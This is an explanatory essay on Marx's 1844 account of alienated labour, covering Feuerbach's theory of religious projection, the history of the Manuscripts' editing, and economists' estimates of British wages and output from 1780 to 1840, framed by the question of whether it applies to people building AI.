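# Marx's 1844 account of alienated labour, and whether it describes people building AI

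## What are the 1844 Manuscripts, and what does a reader need to know first?

The *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844* (the Manuscripts) are three incomplete notebooks that Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of capitalism, wrote in Paris between April and August 1844. They contain his first extended account of alienated labour, the idea that workers who do not own what they make come under its power. Marx left the notebooks unpublished, and they appeared in full only in 1932, nearly fifty years after his death. They became one of the most discussed philosophical texts of the twentieth century.

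### Marx in Paris

Marx was twenty-six in the summer of 1844 and had come to economics by way of philosophy and journalism. He had a doctorate in ancient philosophy and had hoped for a university post at Bonn beside Bruno Bauer, the radical Bible scholar who had guided his dissertation. *Moments of Motion* (Barbour 2022) describes how that hope ended in 1842, when a committee of theologians judged Bauer's work atheist and took away his licence to teach. This also ended Marx's prospects of a post there. He went to work for the *Rheinische Zeitung*, a newspaper that the Prussian authorities suppressed in March 1843. That October he moved to Paris, where he and the writer Arnold Ruge published the only volume of a journal, the *Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher* ("German-French Yearbooks").

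The journal carried a critique of political economy by Friedrich Engels, later Marx's lifelong collaborator. Political economy, as economics was then called, is the study of how a society produces wealth and divides it among wages, profit and rent. According to Musto's *Marx in Paris* (2009), Engels's article and Marx's own contact with Parisian workers turned him to the subject, and he read intensively. Ruge complained in a letter of May 1844 that Marx finished nothing and kept plunging back into "an endless sea of books".

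Nine notebooks survive from these months, with more than 200 pages of copied passages and comments. Marx began with the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say in the winter and reached Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in May and June, reading the British writers in French translation. Musto dates the excerpts from David Ricardo and James Mill to September 1844, after the last of the three Manuscripts, although the third already quotes Mill. Marx therefore alternated between reading and writing, whereas the first editors supposed that he had read the economists first and judged them afterwards. Some of his sharpest remarks on labour are in these notebooks, above all in the notes on Mill.

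He also copied from reports on factory poverty. He took from Wilhelm Schulz, a German writer on production, the claim that hours in the English cotton mills had risen to between twelve and sixteen a day over some twenty-five years, as labour-saving machines came in. He also took Schulz's figure of 20,558 children between eight and twelve in England's steam- and water-driven spinning mills in 1835. He copied a description by the French social investigator Eugène Buret of people who work sixteen hours a day and "scarcely buy the right not to die". Marx has these workers in mind when he writes "the worker", so applying his account to anyone else means asking which parts of it depend on their conditions.

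### Three notebooks and their editors

In the first manuscript, Marx ruled his pages into columns and set out, largely in the economists' own words, what they had to say about wages, profit and rent. On the page he numbered XXII, he turns from reporting their views to making his own argument. This section, which editors later titled "Estranged Labour", runs for only about five of his pages but contains nearly everything that readers now associate with the Manuscripts. In it, Marx poses two further problems, the general nature of private property and how human beings come to alienate their labour. He starts on the first and lists three points about the person who owns the product without working on it, but the manuscript breaks off after he proposes to examine them more closely.

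The second notebook is lost up to page XL, where the surviving text begins mid-sentence. The third covers communism, human needs, money and Hegel's philosophy. In a draft preface near its end, Marx says he will publish separate pamphlets on law, ethics and politics, and later a work connecting them. So he did mean to publish something, though hardly these pages as they stand. He signed a contract for a two-volume critique of politics and political economy before the French government expelled him in February 1845, but the first instalment of his economic work did not appear until 1859.

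Editors made the notes look like a book. Parts of the third manuscript came out in Russian in 1927, and two rival German editions followed in 1932. *The Myth of the ‘Young Marx’* compares them in detail. The Social Democrats Siegfried Landshut and Jacob Peter Mayer announced that they had found Marx's "central work", but they left out the first manuscript, which contains the section on estranged labour. The Moscow edition printed all three manuscripts in order and gave them the title they are now known by. As Barbour points out, both sets of editors also moved the draft preface from the back to the front and turned the discussion of Hegel, which Marx had written in columns beside other material, into a conclusion. No edition reproduced the papers as Marx left them until 1982, when a new one printed them that way alongside a version in the familiar arrangement.

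Scholars still disagree about whether the notes form one work. The historian Jürgen Rojahn, whom Barbour follows, doubts that they "can be regarded as a work at all" if a work means a coherent and more or less planned exposition. Musto likewise holds that anyone who separates them from the excerpt notebooks will misread them. The papers themselves support both scholars, and this is a reason not to treat the Manuscripts as Marx's finished philosophy. The objection is much weaker for the pages on estranged labour, where Marx argues continuously from one numbered point to the next. But the end of that argument is missing, including Marx's answer to the question of where alienation comes from.

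When the Manuscripts were published in 1932, few people expected a theory of alienation from Marx. He had rarely used the word in his published works, and it played no part in the Marxism of the socialist parties before 1914. *Revisiting Marx's Concept of Alienation* treats the publication as the decisive event in the spread of the concept. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse wrote in 1932 that it changed the basis of the whole discussion of Marx's theory of history. After the war, French existentialists and Jesuits took up the notebooks, and readers who disliked Soviet communism found in them a Marx they could set against it. Soviet editors left them out of the main series of the collected works that they began in 1955. This reception started a continuing dispute over whether the older Marx kept the theory or dropped it.

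### The economists' words

Marx openly borrows his vocabulary from the political economists he criticises. He complains that they start from private property as a fact and never explain it, much as a theologian who explains evil by the fall of man assumes what he needs to explain.

*Private property* in the Manuscripts means ownership of the materials, tools and products of labour by people other than those who work with them, not ownership of personal belongings such as a coat or furniture. *Wage labour* is its counterpart, in which someone who has neither land nor capital must hire out his labour to live. Marx describes the wage as the outcome of a struggle in which the employer can hold out longer, so it tends towards what keeps the worker alive and able to raise children. Labour becomes a commodity whose price moves with supply and demand, and the worker is lucky to find a buyer.

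*Capital* is the least familiar of these terms in Marx's usage, although he takes the definition from Smith, who describes it as a quantity of labour "stocked and stored up to be employed". A spinning machine, for example, is past work in durable form. For Smith, a stock of goods counts as capital only when it brings its owner a revenue, and wealth gives its owner the power to buy other people's labour and so command it. Marx combines these statements to argue that if capital is stored-up labour and also commands labour, then people's past work governs their present work through whoever owns the capital.

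He then asks how the worker fares when a society's wealth is falling, when it is rising, and when it has reached its peak. When it is falling, the worker suffers most. Growth raises wages, but it also brings overwork, narrower and more machine-like jobs, and more capital in the hands of employers. Smith himself had predicted that at the peak, competition for jobs would push wages down to bare subsistence. Marx concludes that, on the economists' own premises, the worker is miserable in every case.

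That conclusion depends on the belief that wages keep returning to subsistence, and it would be much weaker wherever they do not. Marx had a partial reply in a passage on relative poverty that he copied from Schulz. If output per head rises by a third in ten years and a worker's pay stays the same, the worker has become relatively poorer. (Schulz puts the loss at a third; as a share of output it is a quarter.) But the theory of alienation does not need the prediction about wages, even though low pay and alienation went together in the mills Marx read about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) notes that alienated labour could in principle be well paid and secure, with limited hours. Marx writes that a forced rise in wages would be "nothing but better payment for the slave".

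### What alienation means

In older English, "alienation" could mean estrangement from God, the legal transfer of property, or madness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines it as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it, a definition that covers most modern uses. The self may be a person or a group, and it may be separated from a thing, an institution, another person, or its own life and nature.

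Two boxers in an Olympic match may dislike each other, and nothing is wrong with that, since a boxer who felt every blow she landed as a blow to herself would box badly. But if one of them goes home and finds that she now loathes and suspects the partner she used to love and trust, she is alienated from that partner. The feeling may be the same in both cases, but she belongs with her partner and not with her opponent. Any theory of alienation therefore needs a standard for what belongs with what, and Marx bases his on an account of human nature that later critics have found hard to accept.

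German has two words for what English calls alienation. *Entäusserung* means externalisation, putting something outside oneself or giving it up, and *Entfremdung* means estrangement, or becoming foreign. Wood (1998), in *Alienation*, traces the philosophical use of both words to Hegel. In both Hegel and Marx, Wood finds a more specific idea than separation, in which people's own essence takes on an external form and dominates them as something hostile. The boxer's estrangement from her partner is not alienation in this sense.

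G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), whose philosophy Marx had studied as a young man in Berlin, set out his version of alienation in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). By "spirit", or mind, Hegel means more than one person's consciousness; it includes the thinking that people carry on together over generations. To know itself, mind has to put itself into works, laws and institutions, which at first seem foreign to it. It overcomes this separation when it recognises them as its own. Marx copied out material from the book's last chapter in the summer of 1844 and took a great deal from it, but he rejected one step. *Revisiting Marx’s Concept of Alienation* explains that for Hegel, alienation comes with every act of putting oneself into an object, whereas for Marx it belongs to wage labour and the economic order around it, and can end when they do.

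The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a distinction between *subjective* and *objective* alienation that makes the disagreement easier to see. Subjective alienation is a matter of experience: someone feels that her life lacks meaning, or that she is not at home in the world. Objective alienation is a fact about her situation. Some separation keeps her from developing and using her essential human powers, which can be true even if she enjoys her life and thinks self-development is overrated. Subjective alienation is still real alienation, since a person who feels estranged is, in that sense, estranged. Objective alienation is more controversial because it lets a theorist tell contented people that something is wrong with their lives.

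If the feeling of alienation and the fact of it can occur separately, a society may have both, either one alone, or neither. Marx usually thought that capitalism has both, and that the feeling follows from the fact. Hegel thought the modern world had only the feeling, because family, economy and state already gave people a home but they failed to see it. So he sought reconciliation, a change of understanding, while Marx wanted institutions to change as well. Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) describes the reverse, in which people in rich societies are content with lives that stunt them. Hegel and Marx both wanted a society with neither the feeling nor the fact.

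Marx also seems to have thought that people could be content, and even prosper, under an arrangement that alienates them. In *The Holy Family*, which he and Engels published in 1845, capitalists share the workers' estrangement but feel at ease in it and even strengthened by it, though his examples were owners rather than employees.

The question is whether AI systems become a power over the people who build them, as Marx thought the worker's product became a power over him. Many of these people are well paid and like their work, so any answer has to consider their situation as well as their feelings.

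## How does Feuerbach explain people being ruled by something they invented?

Marx found his model for a product that rules its makers in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), by the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach (1804–1872). Feuerbach argued that the Christian God consists of human qualities that believers have set apart from themselves and now obey. Engels later described the book's effect on his circle: "we all became at once Feuerbachians". In an 1844 letter, Marx told Feuerbach that two of Feuerbach's later writings had given socialism "a philosophical foundation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Andreas Feuerbach*.

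Feuerbach had attended all of Hegel's Berlin lectures except those on aesthetics. He kept Hegel's idea of a movement from separation to recognition, but held that human beings go through it, rather than mind. He came to think that Hegel had repeated the theologians' mistake by treating human thinking as an absolute mind separate from the people who do the thinking.

### How human powers become a God

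Feuerbach begins with a difference between people and animals. An animal is aware of itself as an individual, he writes, but a human being can also think about the species, about what it is to be human. People do this whenever they think, because thinking is a conversation in which one person takes both parts. Stewart (2021), in *Feuerbach’s Conception of Theology or Philosophy of Religion as Anthropology*, gives the example of shame, which someone can feel when alone, at the thought that another person might see her.

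Feuerbach holds that reason, will and love are the powers of the human species, and that each individual has them only in part. A person can recognise his own limits only if he knows that others exceed them, so a man who reproaches himself for cowardice already knows that other people are braver. These powers can also overpower individuals without religion. A thinker forgets his surroundings, music overwhelms a listener, and a lover gives up his life for someone else. Feuerbach asks whether such a man possesses love or love possesses him. So in his view, God's authority over believers is the authority that their own reason, conscience and love already had over them.

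People then imagine human knowledge, power and love without limits. Everyone knows some things, can do some things and loves some people. Taking away the ignorance, weakness and partiality leaves a being who knows everything, can do everything and loves everyone. Matz (2025), in *Feuerbach’s Anthropomorphic Critique of Kant’s Theism*, stresses that for Feuerbach the imagination removes these limits, using materials from ordinary experience.

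The idea of perfection becomes God when people treat it as a separate person with a mind and will of his own. Feuerbach's verb for this is *vergegenständlichen*. Scholars usually speak of "projection", but Stewart points out that the verb literally means to make something into an object. Marx uses the noun from the same verb, usually translated as "objectification", for what workers do when they put their abilities into a thing they make.

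Believers do not know that they have done any of this, so "invented" is slightly misleading, since it suggests that someone once made God up deliberately. Feuerbach describes religion as people's first, indirect knowledge of themselves, and as no more arbitrary than art or language. He thinks humanity first meets its own nature as another being, just as a child sees what a human being is in other people before she finds it in herself. He gives no evidence for this parallel. He is more persuasive when he remarks that followers of every religion can see that the gods of older religions were human creations, but make an exception for their own.

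Finally, having made their own nature into a person, people come to see themselves as someone for him to watch, judge and save. They believe that their good impulses come from him, and they look weak and wicked beside his perfection. Feuerbach calls this the secret of religion. He does not regard it as pure humiliation, because the God before whom people abase themselves cares most about their salvation. He compares the process to the circulation of the blood, which the arteries carry outwards and the veins bring back, but people receive their own goodness back as a gift from somebody else.

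### "God is love"

In the sentence "God is wise", "God" is the subject and "wise" is the predicate, which states a quality of the subject. Believers suppose that the quality depends on God. Feuerbach argues that the idea of God depends on the ideas of justice, kindness and wisdom, because a God who was unjust, unkind and foolish would be no God. Those ideas do not depend on God, since justice would still be worth having if God did not exist. The Greeks made Zeus the strongest of the gods because they already thought strength glorious, and the ancient Germans, whose highest virtue was the warrior's, had a god of war as their supreme god. People revere the quality first and then attach it to a person. Feuerbach corrects the mistake by making the predicate the subject, so that "God is wise" becomes "wisdom is divine".

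Feuerbach gives a chapter to love. The usual reading of "God is love" makes love only one of God's qualities, so he would still be someone without it. He also has omnipotence, "a severe power not bound by love". Feuerbach thinks this other God, who could do without love, always lurks behind the loving one, and that fanatics imagine him delighting in the blood of heretics.

He then uses the doctrine of the Incarnation, that God became a man in Jesus, to argue that Christians themselves rank love above God. If love for human beings could make God give up his majesty, love is "a higher power and truth than deity". God loves people for their own good, as one decent person loves another, whereas the devil loves them for his own advantage. God also pities them, and Feuerbach holds that nobody can pity without being able to suffer. He concludes that there is only one kind of love, and that it is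 human.

In Feuerbach's account, each person loves only some others, and often selfishly. People imagine love without these limits and place it in a being who loves all mankind. They then explain their own love as an effect of his, in the words "We love God because he first loved us". A believer learns that she has worth because God loves her, and she loves other people because God does. When she sees that the love was human from the start, she replaces that sentence with "love is divine" and can love other people for their own sake.

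Feuerbach thinks this change matters a great deal, because as long as love is only an attribute of God, believers can sacrifice it to him. This part of his argument does not depend on atheism, since a Christian could agree that a God without love would not deserve worship. His claim that divine love can be nothing more than human love is weaker, because it assumes that love is the same everywhere, which a theologian has no reason to accept.

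### What believers give up

"In order to enrich God, man must become poor," Feuerbach writes, and Marx would soon describe workers and their products in much the same terms. Feuerbach means that the more human qualities people place in God, the fewer they allow themselves. Believers give up their reason because they think they can know God only through what he reveals, and they give up their goodness because they think human nature is corrupt. Yet the God they describe reasons like a human being, even adjusting his revelations to what people can understand, as a teacher does with pupils.

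His most concrete examples concern sex and marriage. Monks who vowed chastity had an ideal woman in the Virgin Mary, and the more they loved her, the more easily they did without actual women. Nuns had a heavenly bridegroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view that Christianity, even where it permits marriage, represses and punishes the desires of the body instead of hallowing and satisfying them. Feuerbach adds that Christians lost the idea of humanity as a whole, because people who have everything in God feel no need to make up for their own deficiencies through a common culture.

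The charge that religion impoverishes people depends on there being no God to enrich them. Feuerbach himself says that people keep in God what they deny themselves, and enjoy it there in a far richer form. If God does not exist, this compensation is imaginary, and a nun gives up marriage for a bridegroom who exists only in her mind. But if God does exist, she may be better off.

Theological critics objected that *The Essence of Christianity* described Catholics and had little to do with Protestants. Feuerbach answered in 1844 with a study of Martin Luther, who stressed human depravity yet taught that God exists for people's benefit. He concluded that Luther's contempt for human nature was an indirect form of self-love. This reading preserves his general thesis but softens his claim that people lose whatever they attribute to God, because Luther's Christians get it back through Christ.

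### Recognition as the cure

If the trouble is that people mistake their own nature for another being, it ends when they recognise that nature as theirs. They do not need any new powers, since they had them all along. In religion God comes first and love of other people follows from love of him. Feuerbach wants the order reversed, so that love of other people becomes the highest law, and he sums this up in the Latin motto *Homo homini Deus est*, "man is God to man". (His contemporary Max Stirner attacked him over this idea of Man, and Feuerbach denied that it placed a new being above people.)

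He thought history was already moving this way. People once believed that God had commanded them to keep clean, and later regarded cleanliness as their own affair. He illustrates the change with a disparaging contrast between ancient Israel and Christianity, but his general claim does not depend on it. He expected that what people regarded as atheism in his time would later be regarded as religion.

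In 1842 Feuerbach still preferred to call his view "anthropotheism" rather than atheism, and in the preface to the second edition a year later he insisted that he had never called religion an absurdity. Stewart doubts that he was sincere, since a pious Christian can hardly pray to her own best qualities or seek comfort from them. Stewart sides with Engels, who remarked that if religion can exist without its God, alchemy can exist without the philosopher's stone. The criticism is fair, but it only undermines Feuerbach's claim to have preserved religion. If recognizing God's qualities as their own works as Feuerbach says, people keep those qualities and are no longer ruled by God.

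### Could a projected God exist?

Even if Feuerbach is right about where the idea of God comes from, it does not follow that there is no God. A man who longs for a letter may imagine it in detail, and the letter may still arrive. Yet Feuerbach seems to make this inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs him as reasoning that if all the attributes believers give God derive from human consciousness or from nature, then God has no existence apart from these.

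Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) had given a similar account without reaching that conclusion. As Matz explains, Kant held that human reason produces the idea of God, turns it into an object and then into a person. But he left open that such a being might exist beyond anything people can experience. Matz finds Feuerbach's criticism of Kant plausible, but the comparison shows that atheism needs a further argument. The sociologist Peter Berger, who analysed religion as a human projection in the 1960s, drew the same distinction, observing that people produce mathematics out of their own heads and it nevertheless fits the physical world.

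From the 1920s, the Protestant theologian Karl Barth used Feuerbach to criticise liberal theology, which Friedrich Schleiermacher had founded on human religious feeling at the start of the nineteenth century. Barth argued that Feuerbach had only drawn liberal theology's logical conclusion, because a theology that starts from people has no defence when Feuerbach says that it never gets beyond them. Barth wanted to start from God's revelation instead. Feuerbach would answer that the content of revelation is human too, since God always turns out to speak and plan as people do. But a God who wanted people to understand him would have to address them in terms they could grasp, so this resemblance fits both views.

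Feuerbach's second reply is to anyone who admits that the qualities are human but supposes that God may be different in himself. If a bird had a God, he says, that God would have wings, and it would be ridiculous for the bird to wonder whether God really had them, because nothing in its experience could give the question any sense. This is ingenious, but the example undermines his argument. Readers laugh at the bird because they can see that wings are not the highest thing there is, and the bird cannot. The bird's inability to imagine anything higher does not prove that nothing higher exists, and the same is true of people.

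The theory of projection can still weaken the case for God. If human powers and wishes explain everything believers say about him, the fact that many people believe gives little reason to agree with them, and the argument has to rest on other evidence. The objection matters less outside religion, because nobody doubts that a loom or a computer program exists. The dispute there is whether the power these things have over people comes from people themselves.

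### Why do people project at all?

In *Theses On Feuerbach*, eleven short notes from the spring of 1845, Marx accepts that religion has a human origin but complains that Feuerbach stops there. His fourth thesis grants that Feuerbach has traced the religious world back to a secular one, but objects that he hasn't explained why the secular world produces a second world in the clouds. Marx thinks the explanation must lie in the secular world's own "cleavages and self-contradictions". Once we know that the earthly family is the secret of the holy family of Jesus, Mary and Joseph, he says, we have to criticise and change the earthly family. Both the version that Engels edited in 1888 and Marx's own text, first published in 1924, make this point.

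Feuerbach says what the monks put into the figure of Mary, and that their vows made her more important to them. He does not explain what in their society made such vows attractive, or why monasteries filled in some periods and emptied in others.

It would be wrong, though, to say that Feuerbach had no view about why people project. In 1841 he already mentions human want and misery, and he treats projection as a necessary stage in self-knowledge. In the Luther study, which Marx had read and praised, he brings in the wish for a happiness free from death and from the limits that nature sets. Later he argued that religion grows out of people's dependence on nature, and that they worship beings whom they imagine able to grant their wishes. These are real explanations, but they appeal to conditions that all human beings share, whereas Marx wants causes that belong to a particular society and that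 people could remove. (His sixth thesis extends the complaint to Feuerbach's idea of a human essence.)

Marx's explanation is also incomplete. In the fourth thesis he sets the task of tracing religious beliefs to contradictions in social life, but he does not trace any particular belief to a particular contradiction. And if people create gods partly because they die, no change in the family or the economy will remove that cause. But his objection to Feuerbach's cure is strong whichever explanation is right, since someone who invented a protector because she was in danger does not become safe by learning that she invented him.

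### The pattern

Feuerbach's account of religion contains six features that can be looked for elsewhere:

1. The power comes from people's own abilities.
2. It combines what is scattered among many people, so it exceeds any one of them.
3. It appears to them as independent, and they do not recognise their own part in it.
4. It directs them, and they judge themselves by its standard.
5. What they credit it with, they deny or give up in themselves.
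6. Its hold ends when they recognise it as their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this religion as a clear case of *fetishism*, the form of alienation in which a human creation escapes its makers' control, appears independent and dominates them. That definition covers the first, third and fourth features. The fifth feature makes the arrangement harmful in the way Feuerbach describes. The sixth is the most doubtful outside religion, because it suits a power that exists only as long as people believe in it. Marx later wrote in *Capital* that people are "governed by the products of [their] own brain" in religion, and by the products of their own hands in capitalist production. But a factory keeps its power over its workers even when they know who built it.

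## How does a worker's product become a power over the worker?

Marx's section on estranged labour begins with what he calls "an actual economic fact", that the worker becomes poorer the more wealth he produces. The more commodities he makes, the cheaper a commodity he becomes himself, and people lose value as fast as things gain it. In his draft preface, Marx assures readers who know political economy that he reached his results by "a wholly empirical analysis", so it is fair to ask whether this claim was true.

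Marx says the fact that workers become poorer as they produce more wealth "expresses merely" that labour's product confronts them as an alien thing and an independent power. He moves from low pay to this much larger claim in a single sentence, and the rest of the page gives the steps in between.

### Making a thing and losing it

A weaver who turns yarn into cloth puts her skill and her hours into something that outlasts the working day. Marx calls this objectification, and he thinks it happens in all successful labour. It is not harmful in itself. If she weaves a blanket for her own bed, she has objectified her labour in something she keeps and uses.

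But "under these economic conditions", Marx continues, objectification appears as "loss of the object and bondage to it". The worker loses the product, as when a weaver leaves her cloth at the mill. Marx also means that the worker lacks the things he needs to live and to work. Even a job becomes an object that he can get only with great effort and with irregular interruptions.

Marx explains the bondage through nature, which gives people the "means of life" in two senses, as materials to work on and as food and shelter. When other people own both, the worker needs an owner to give him work, and he needs the wage from that work to eat. Marx calls him a servant of his object because he can stay alive only by working and must stay alive to work.

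*The Shape of Estrangement in Marx's 1844 Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts* (Bárzana, 2026) offers a good explanation of why Marx moves so quickly from poverty to the alien product. On this reading, Marx asks what must already be true for masses of workers to go without what they make when nobody is openly stealing it, and he answers that it never belonged to them. A carpenter who owns the oak and the tools keeps the table he makes, but if someone else owns them, the table is already that person's and nobody has to take it from him.

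This shows why losing the materials comes before losing the product, but the inference is weaker than Bárzana suggests. A carpenter with his own oak and tools can also grow poorer by producing more, if all the other carpenters do the same and the price of tables collapses. So neither poverty amid rising output nor someone else's ownership of the product proves the other, though Marx treats the two as one fact.

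### What "alien power" claims

Marx makes three claims when he calls the worker's product an "alien power". The product belongs to someone else. It is independent of the worker, continuing to exist and have effects without her, whatever she intended. And it works against her, since what she and others like her have made leaves her worse off or less free.

Any of these can be true without the others. A tailor with his own shop has no reason to complain that a coat he sells then belongs to the customer. A bridge carries traffic long after its engineer has retired, and she may drive over it herself. A farmer may drown when a dam he built and owns bursts above his house.

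Marx says the worker's alienation means that his labour becomes an object, that this object is independent of him and foreign to him, and that it becomes "a power on its own confronting him". Marx regards the first step, objectification, as normal, and almost anything durable is independent of its maker. His complaint must therefore rest on ownership and harm, and he needs to explain how ownership leads to harm.

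Marx writes that the worker falls "under the sway of his product, capital". Capital is what the owner builds up from selling the cloth a weaver makes. The cloth itself has no power over the weaver once a merchant has shipped it to Hamburg. No single weaver made the capital of a cotton mill; generations of weavers, spinners and machine-builders did. Capital is therefore "his product" only in the sense that workers made it as a group, though its effects fall on each of them separately.

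### A weaver pays for a loom

Marx explains the mechanism in the earlier notebook section on wages, where he asks what happens to workers in a growing economy. He argues that an economy grows when its capital grows, and since capital is stored-up labour, growth means employers keep more and more of what workers produce. The worker then faces his own past labour "as another man's property", and fewer people come to own the things he needs to live and work.

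In this invented example, a weaver's cloth sells each week for £10 more than the yarn and other materials cost. Her employer pays her £6 and keeps £4. After fifty weeks he has kept £200, which he spends on a new loom that makes as much cloth as three weavers did before. A beginner can learn to run it in a few weeks. He now needs fewer weavers to fill his orders, and when she asks for her usual £6, he offers £5. She accepts because the weavers he no longer needs would take £5 if she refused. The loom that her year of work paid for has weakened her bargaining position and so lowered her wage.

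The illustration takes the £4 as given and shows where it goes, so it does not depend on the theory of surplus value, Marx's later account of where the £4 comes from. According to that theory, the worker sells her capacity to work, and the employer gains the difference between what that capacity costs him and what it produces. The editors of Marx's *Wages (draft for lectures)* note that he had not yet worked this theory out in the 1840s.

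An economist might object that the £4 is fair payment for the employer's capital, risk and trouble. Even if it is, the loom still belongs to him, and he can still offer her £5. But if his capital also helped to pay for the loom, it may not be her product at all. Marx would answer that this capital is itself the stored-up labour of earlier workers. On that definition, workers made the loom, but showing that they ought to own it would take a separate argument about who deserves what.

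Division of labour also weakens the weaver's position, because it has already cut her job down to a few repeated movements that a machine can take over. Marx writes that because the worker has sunk to the level of a machine, the machine can confront him as a competitor. He adds that the employer can move his money to another trade if weaving stops paying, whereas someone trained only as a weaver cannot easily follow it.

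The harm depends on both the loom and who owns it. If she had kept the whole £10 and bought the loom herself, it would have shortened her day or raised her income, though other weavers' looms could still have driven down the price of her cloth.

The last step of the illustration is the least certain. If the new loom makes cloth so cheap that the mill sells four times as much, the employer may need more weavers and have to offer £7. Marx gives reasons in his notebook to expect £5, but only wage records can show whether wages rise or fall.

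### Gods and looms

Marx compares alienated labour to religion: "The more man puts into God, the less he retains in himself." This is Feuerbach's claim that people deny themselves what they attribute to God. Labour resembles religion in this way, because the £4 a week that bought the owner's loom is £4 a week that the weaver did not have.

Marx's comparison of the worker to a religious believer breaks down because nothing actually leaves the believer. If Feuerbach is right, a nun who attributes all goodness to God is as good as she ever was, and she can recover her good opinion of herself by changing her mind. But a weaver's money and hours are gone, and the loom runs whatever anyone believes about it.

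Unlike the loom's existence, its ownership depends partly on what people accept. The loom is the employer's only because courts, police and most of his neighbours treat it as his. If all of them stopped, his power would vanish, much as God's does in Feuerbach when people stop believing. But while a believer can free herself from God on her own, if a single weaver rejects her employer's title to the loom and takes it home, the police will still enforce it.

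A second difference is that hours and money run out when people spend them, while abilities usually grow with use. "The more he puts in, the less he retains" is therefore true of hours and money, but a weaver who does varied and difficult work will become better at it. Marx writes that "the more ingenious labor becomes, the less ingenious becomes the worker", which is plausible for someone who ties broken threads for fourteen hours a day. It is not true of work in general, though the comparison with religion makes it seem so.

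### The charge against Hegel

Marx's criticism of Hegel rests on the distinction between making a thing and losing it. In the third manuscript, Marx argues that Hegel treats human beings as pure self-consciousness, so anything solid and external seems alien simply because it is an object. Self-consciousness, Marx says, takes offence "not at estranged objectivity, but at objectivity as such".

If alienation came from the mere existence of objects, the only cure would be to get rid of them, and a philosopher can do this only in thought, by recognising that they came from mind. Marx objects that this "leaves its object in existence in the real world". A weaver who followed Hegel's advice would come to see the mill as a work of human reason but would still work there for the same wage. Marx thinks this is how Hegel comes to accept religion and the state as they are.

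Marx himself thinks that needing things outside oneself is no defect. Hunger needs food, and a plant needs the sun. A being with nothing outside it would be "a non-being", he says, a mere product of thought. He therefore insists that communism would not mean giving up the things people have made or going back to a primitive simplicity. People would still make looms, and the looms would still be separate from them, but a loom would no longer belong to one person and have power over another.

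The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more familiar version of the same mistake, the view that work has been a necessary evil since the Fall, which some writers call "Christian". People who hold this view confuse labour with the stunted form of it that most people have known. The confusion is understandable, since someone who has only worked in a mill has little reason to distinguish the two.

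Marx bases his charge against Hegel mainly on the last chapter of the *Phenomenology*, and it fits that chapter better than the book as a whole. He grants that the earlier chapters on wealth, state power and religion contain the elements of a real criticism of them, and he praises Hegel for seeing that human beings make themselves through their own labour. Marx's own position is also closer to Hegel's than the charge suggests. In the same pages he says that humanity can bring out all its powers and treat them as objects, but that "to begin with" this is possible only in the form of estrangement. So he treats alienation as a stage that history had to pass through, not as part of making things as such. A weaver can make a blanket for her own bed without alienation, but Marx leaves it to the future to show whether a whole industry can make things without it.

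### Did workers get poorer as they produced more?

Marx's evidence was a mixture of economists' reasoning, factory reports and Schulz's statistics. Economic historians have since built long series of British wages and output, which can be used to test his starting fact.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 12 per cent. He named the period after Engels, who described it in an 1845 book. Over the same decades, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent towards 50, and profits' share rose from about 20 per cent to over 40. Allen's explanation, which is close to the story of the weaver, is that new technology increased the demand for capital and raised the rate of profit, and owners saved part of their profits to pay for the machinery.

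Even so, 12 per cent is a rise. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein, whose wage index Allen used, adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. That is a miserable gain for seventy years of industrial growth, but it is still a gain, and Marx writes that the worker becomes poorer.

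Marx might reply that averages mislead, as Schulz says in a passage Marx had copied out. Schulz imagines a thousand skilled workers who earn seven times as much as fifty years ago, and a million others whose pay has not changed. Averaging the two categories shows pay quadrupling, although hardly anyone is better off. This is a good objection to averaging categories of different sizes as if they were equal, but not to an average that counts every worker equally, which in Schulz's example would rise by less than 1 per cent. Even so, a slow rise in the average can hide the ruin of a particular trade.

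The best case for Marx's fact is therefore the relative one, that workers' pay grew more slowly than their output. Later work has narrowed the gap. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer output figures to calculate that output per worker rose by 38.4 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and reported that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives wage growth of 18 per cent. Other historians put wages much higher. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, argue that day-wage estimates understate incomes in this period because nobody knows how many days people worked, so they used the pay of workers hired by the year. Gregory Clark's series is more optimistic still.

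| Estimate | What it measures | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | Output per worker | 46% |
| Crafts | Output per worker | 38.4% |
| Feinstein | Real wages | 12% |
| Allen's own index | Real wages | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Real wages | 35% |
| Clark | Real wages | 46.5% |

By Clark's figures, workers' pay grew faster than output, so the relative version of Marx's fact fails too. Allen finds those figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series. Humphries and Weisdorf attribute early growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more. If part of the extra income came from working more days, that part came from the overwork that Marx expected higher pay to bring.

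Crafts also examined who gained. A weaver produces cloth but spends her wages on a range of things, and the price of cloth was falling fast. Even if her employer paid her the same share of what the cloth sold for, her wages would buy little more than before. Crafts therefore measured wages against the prices of what the economy produced, which is the right comparison for dividing up national income. He found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, but mostly at the expense of landowners. If he is right, workers did progress slowly, but employers did not take the gains that workers missed.

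It is also not certain that machines held wages down. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, attribute the stagnation in wages to rapid population growth. Crafts calculates that, under the conditions of earlier centuries, the extra population of 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. On this view, the main reason the weaver cannot insist on £6 is that there are so many other weavers.

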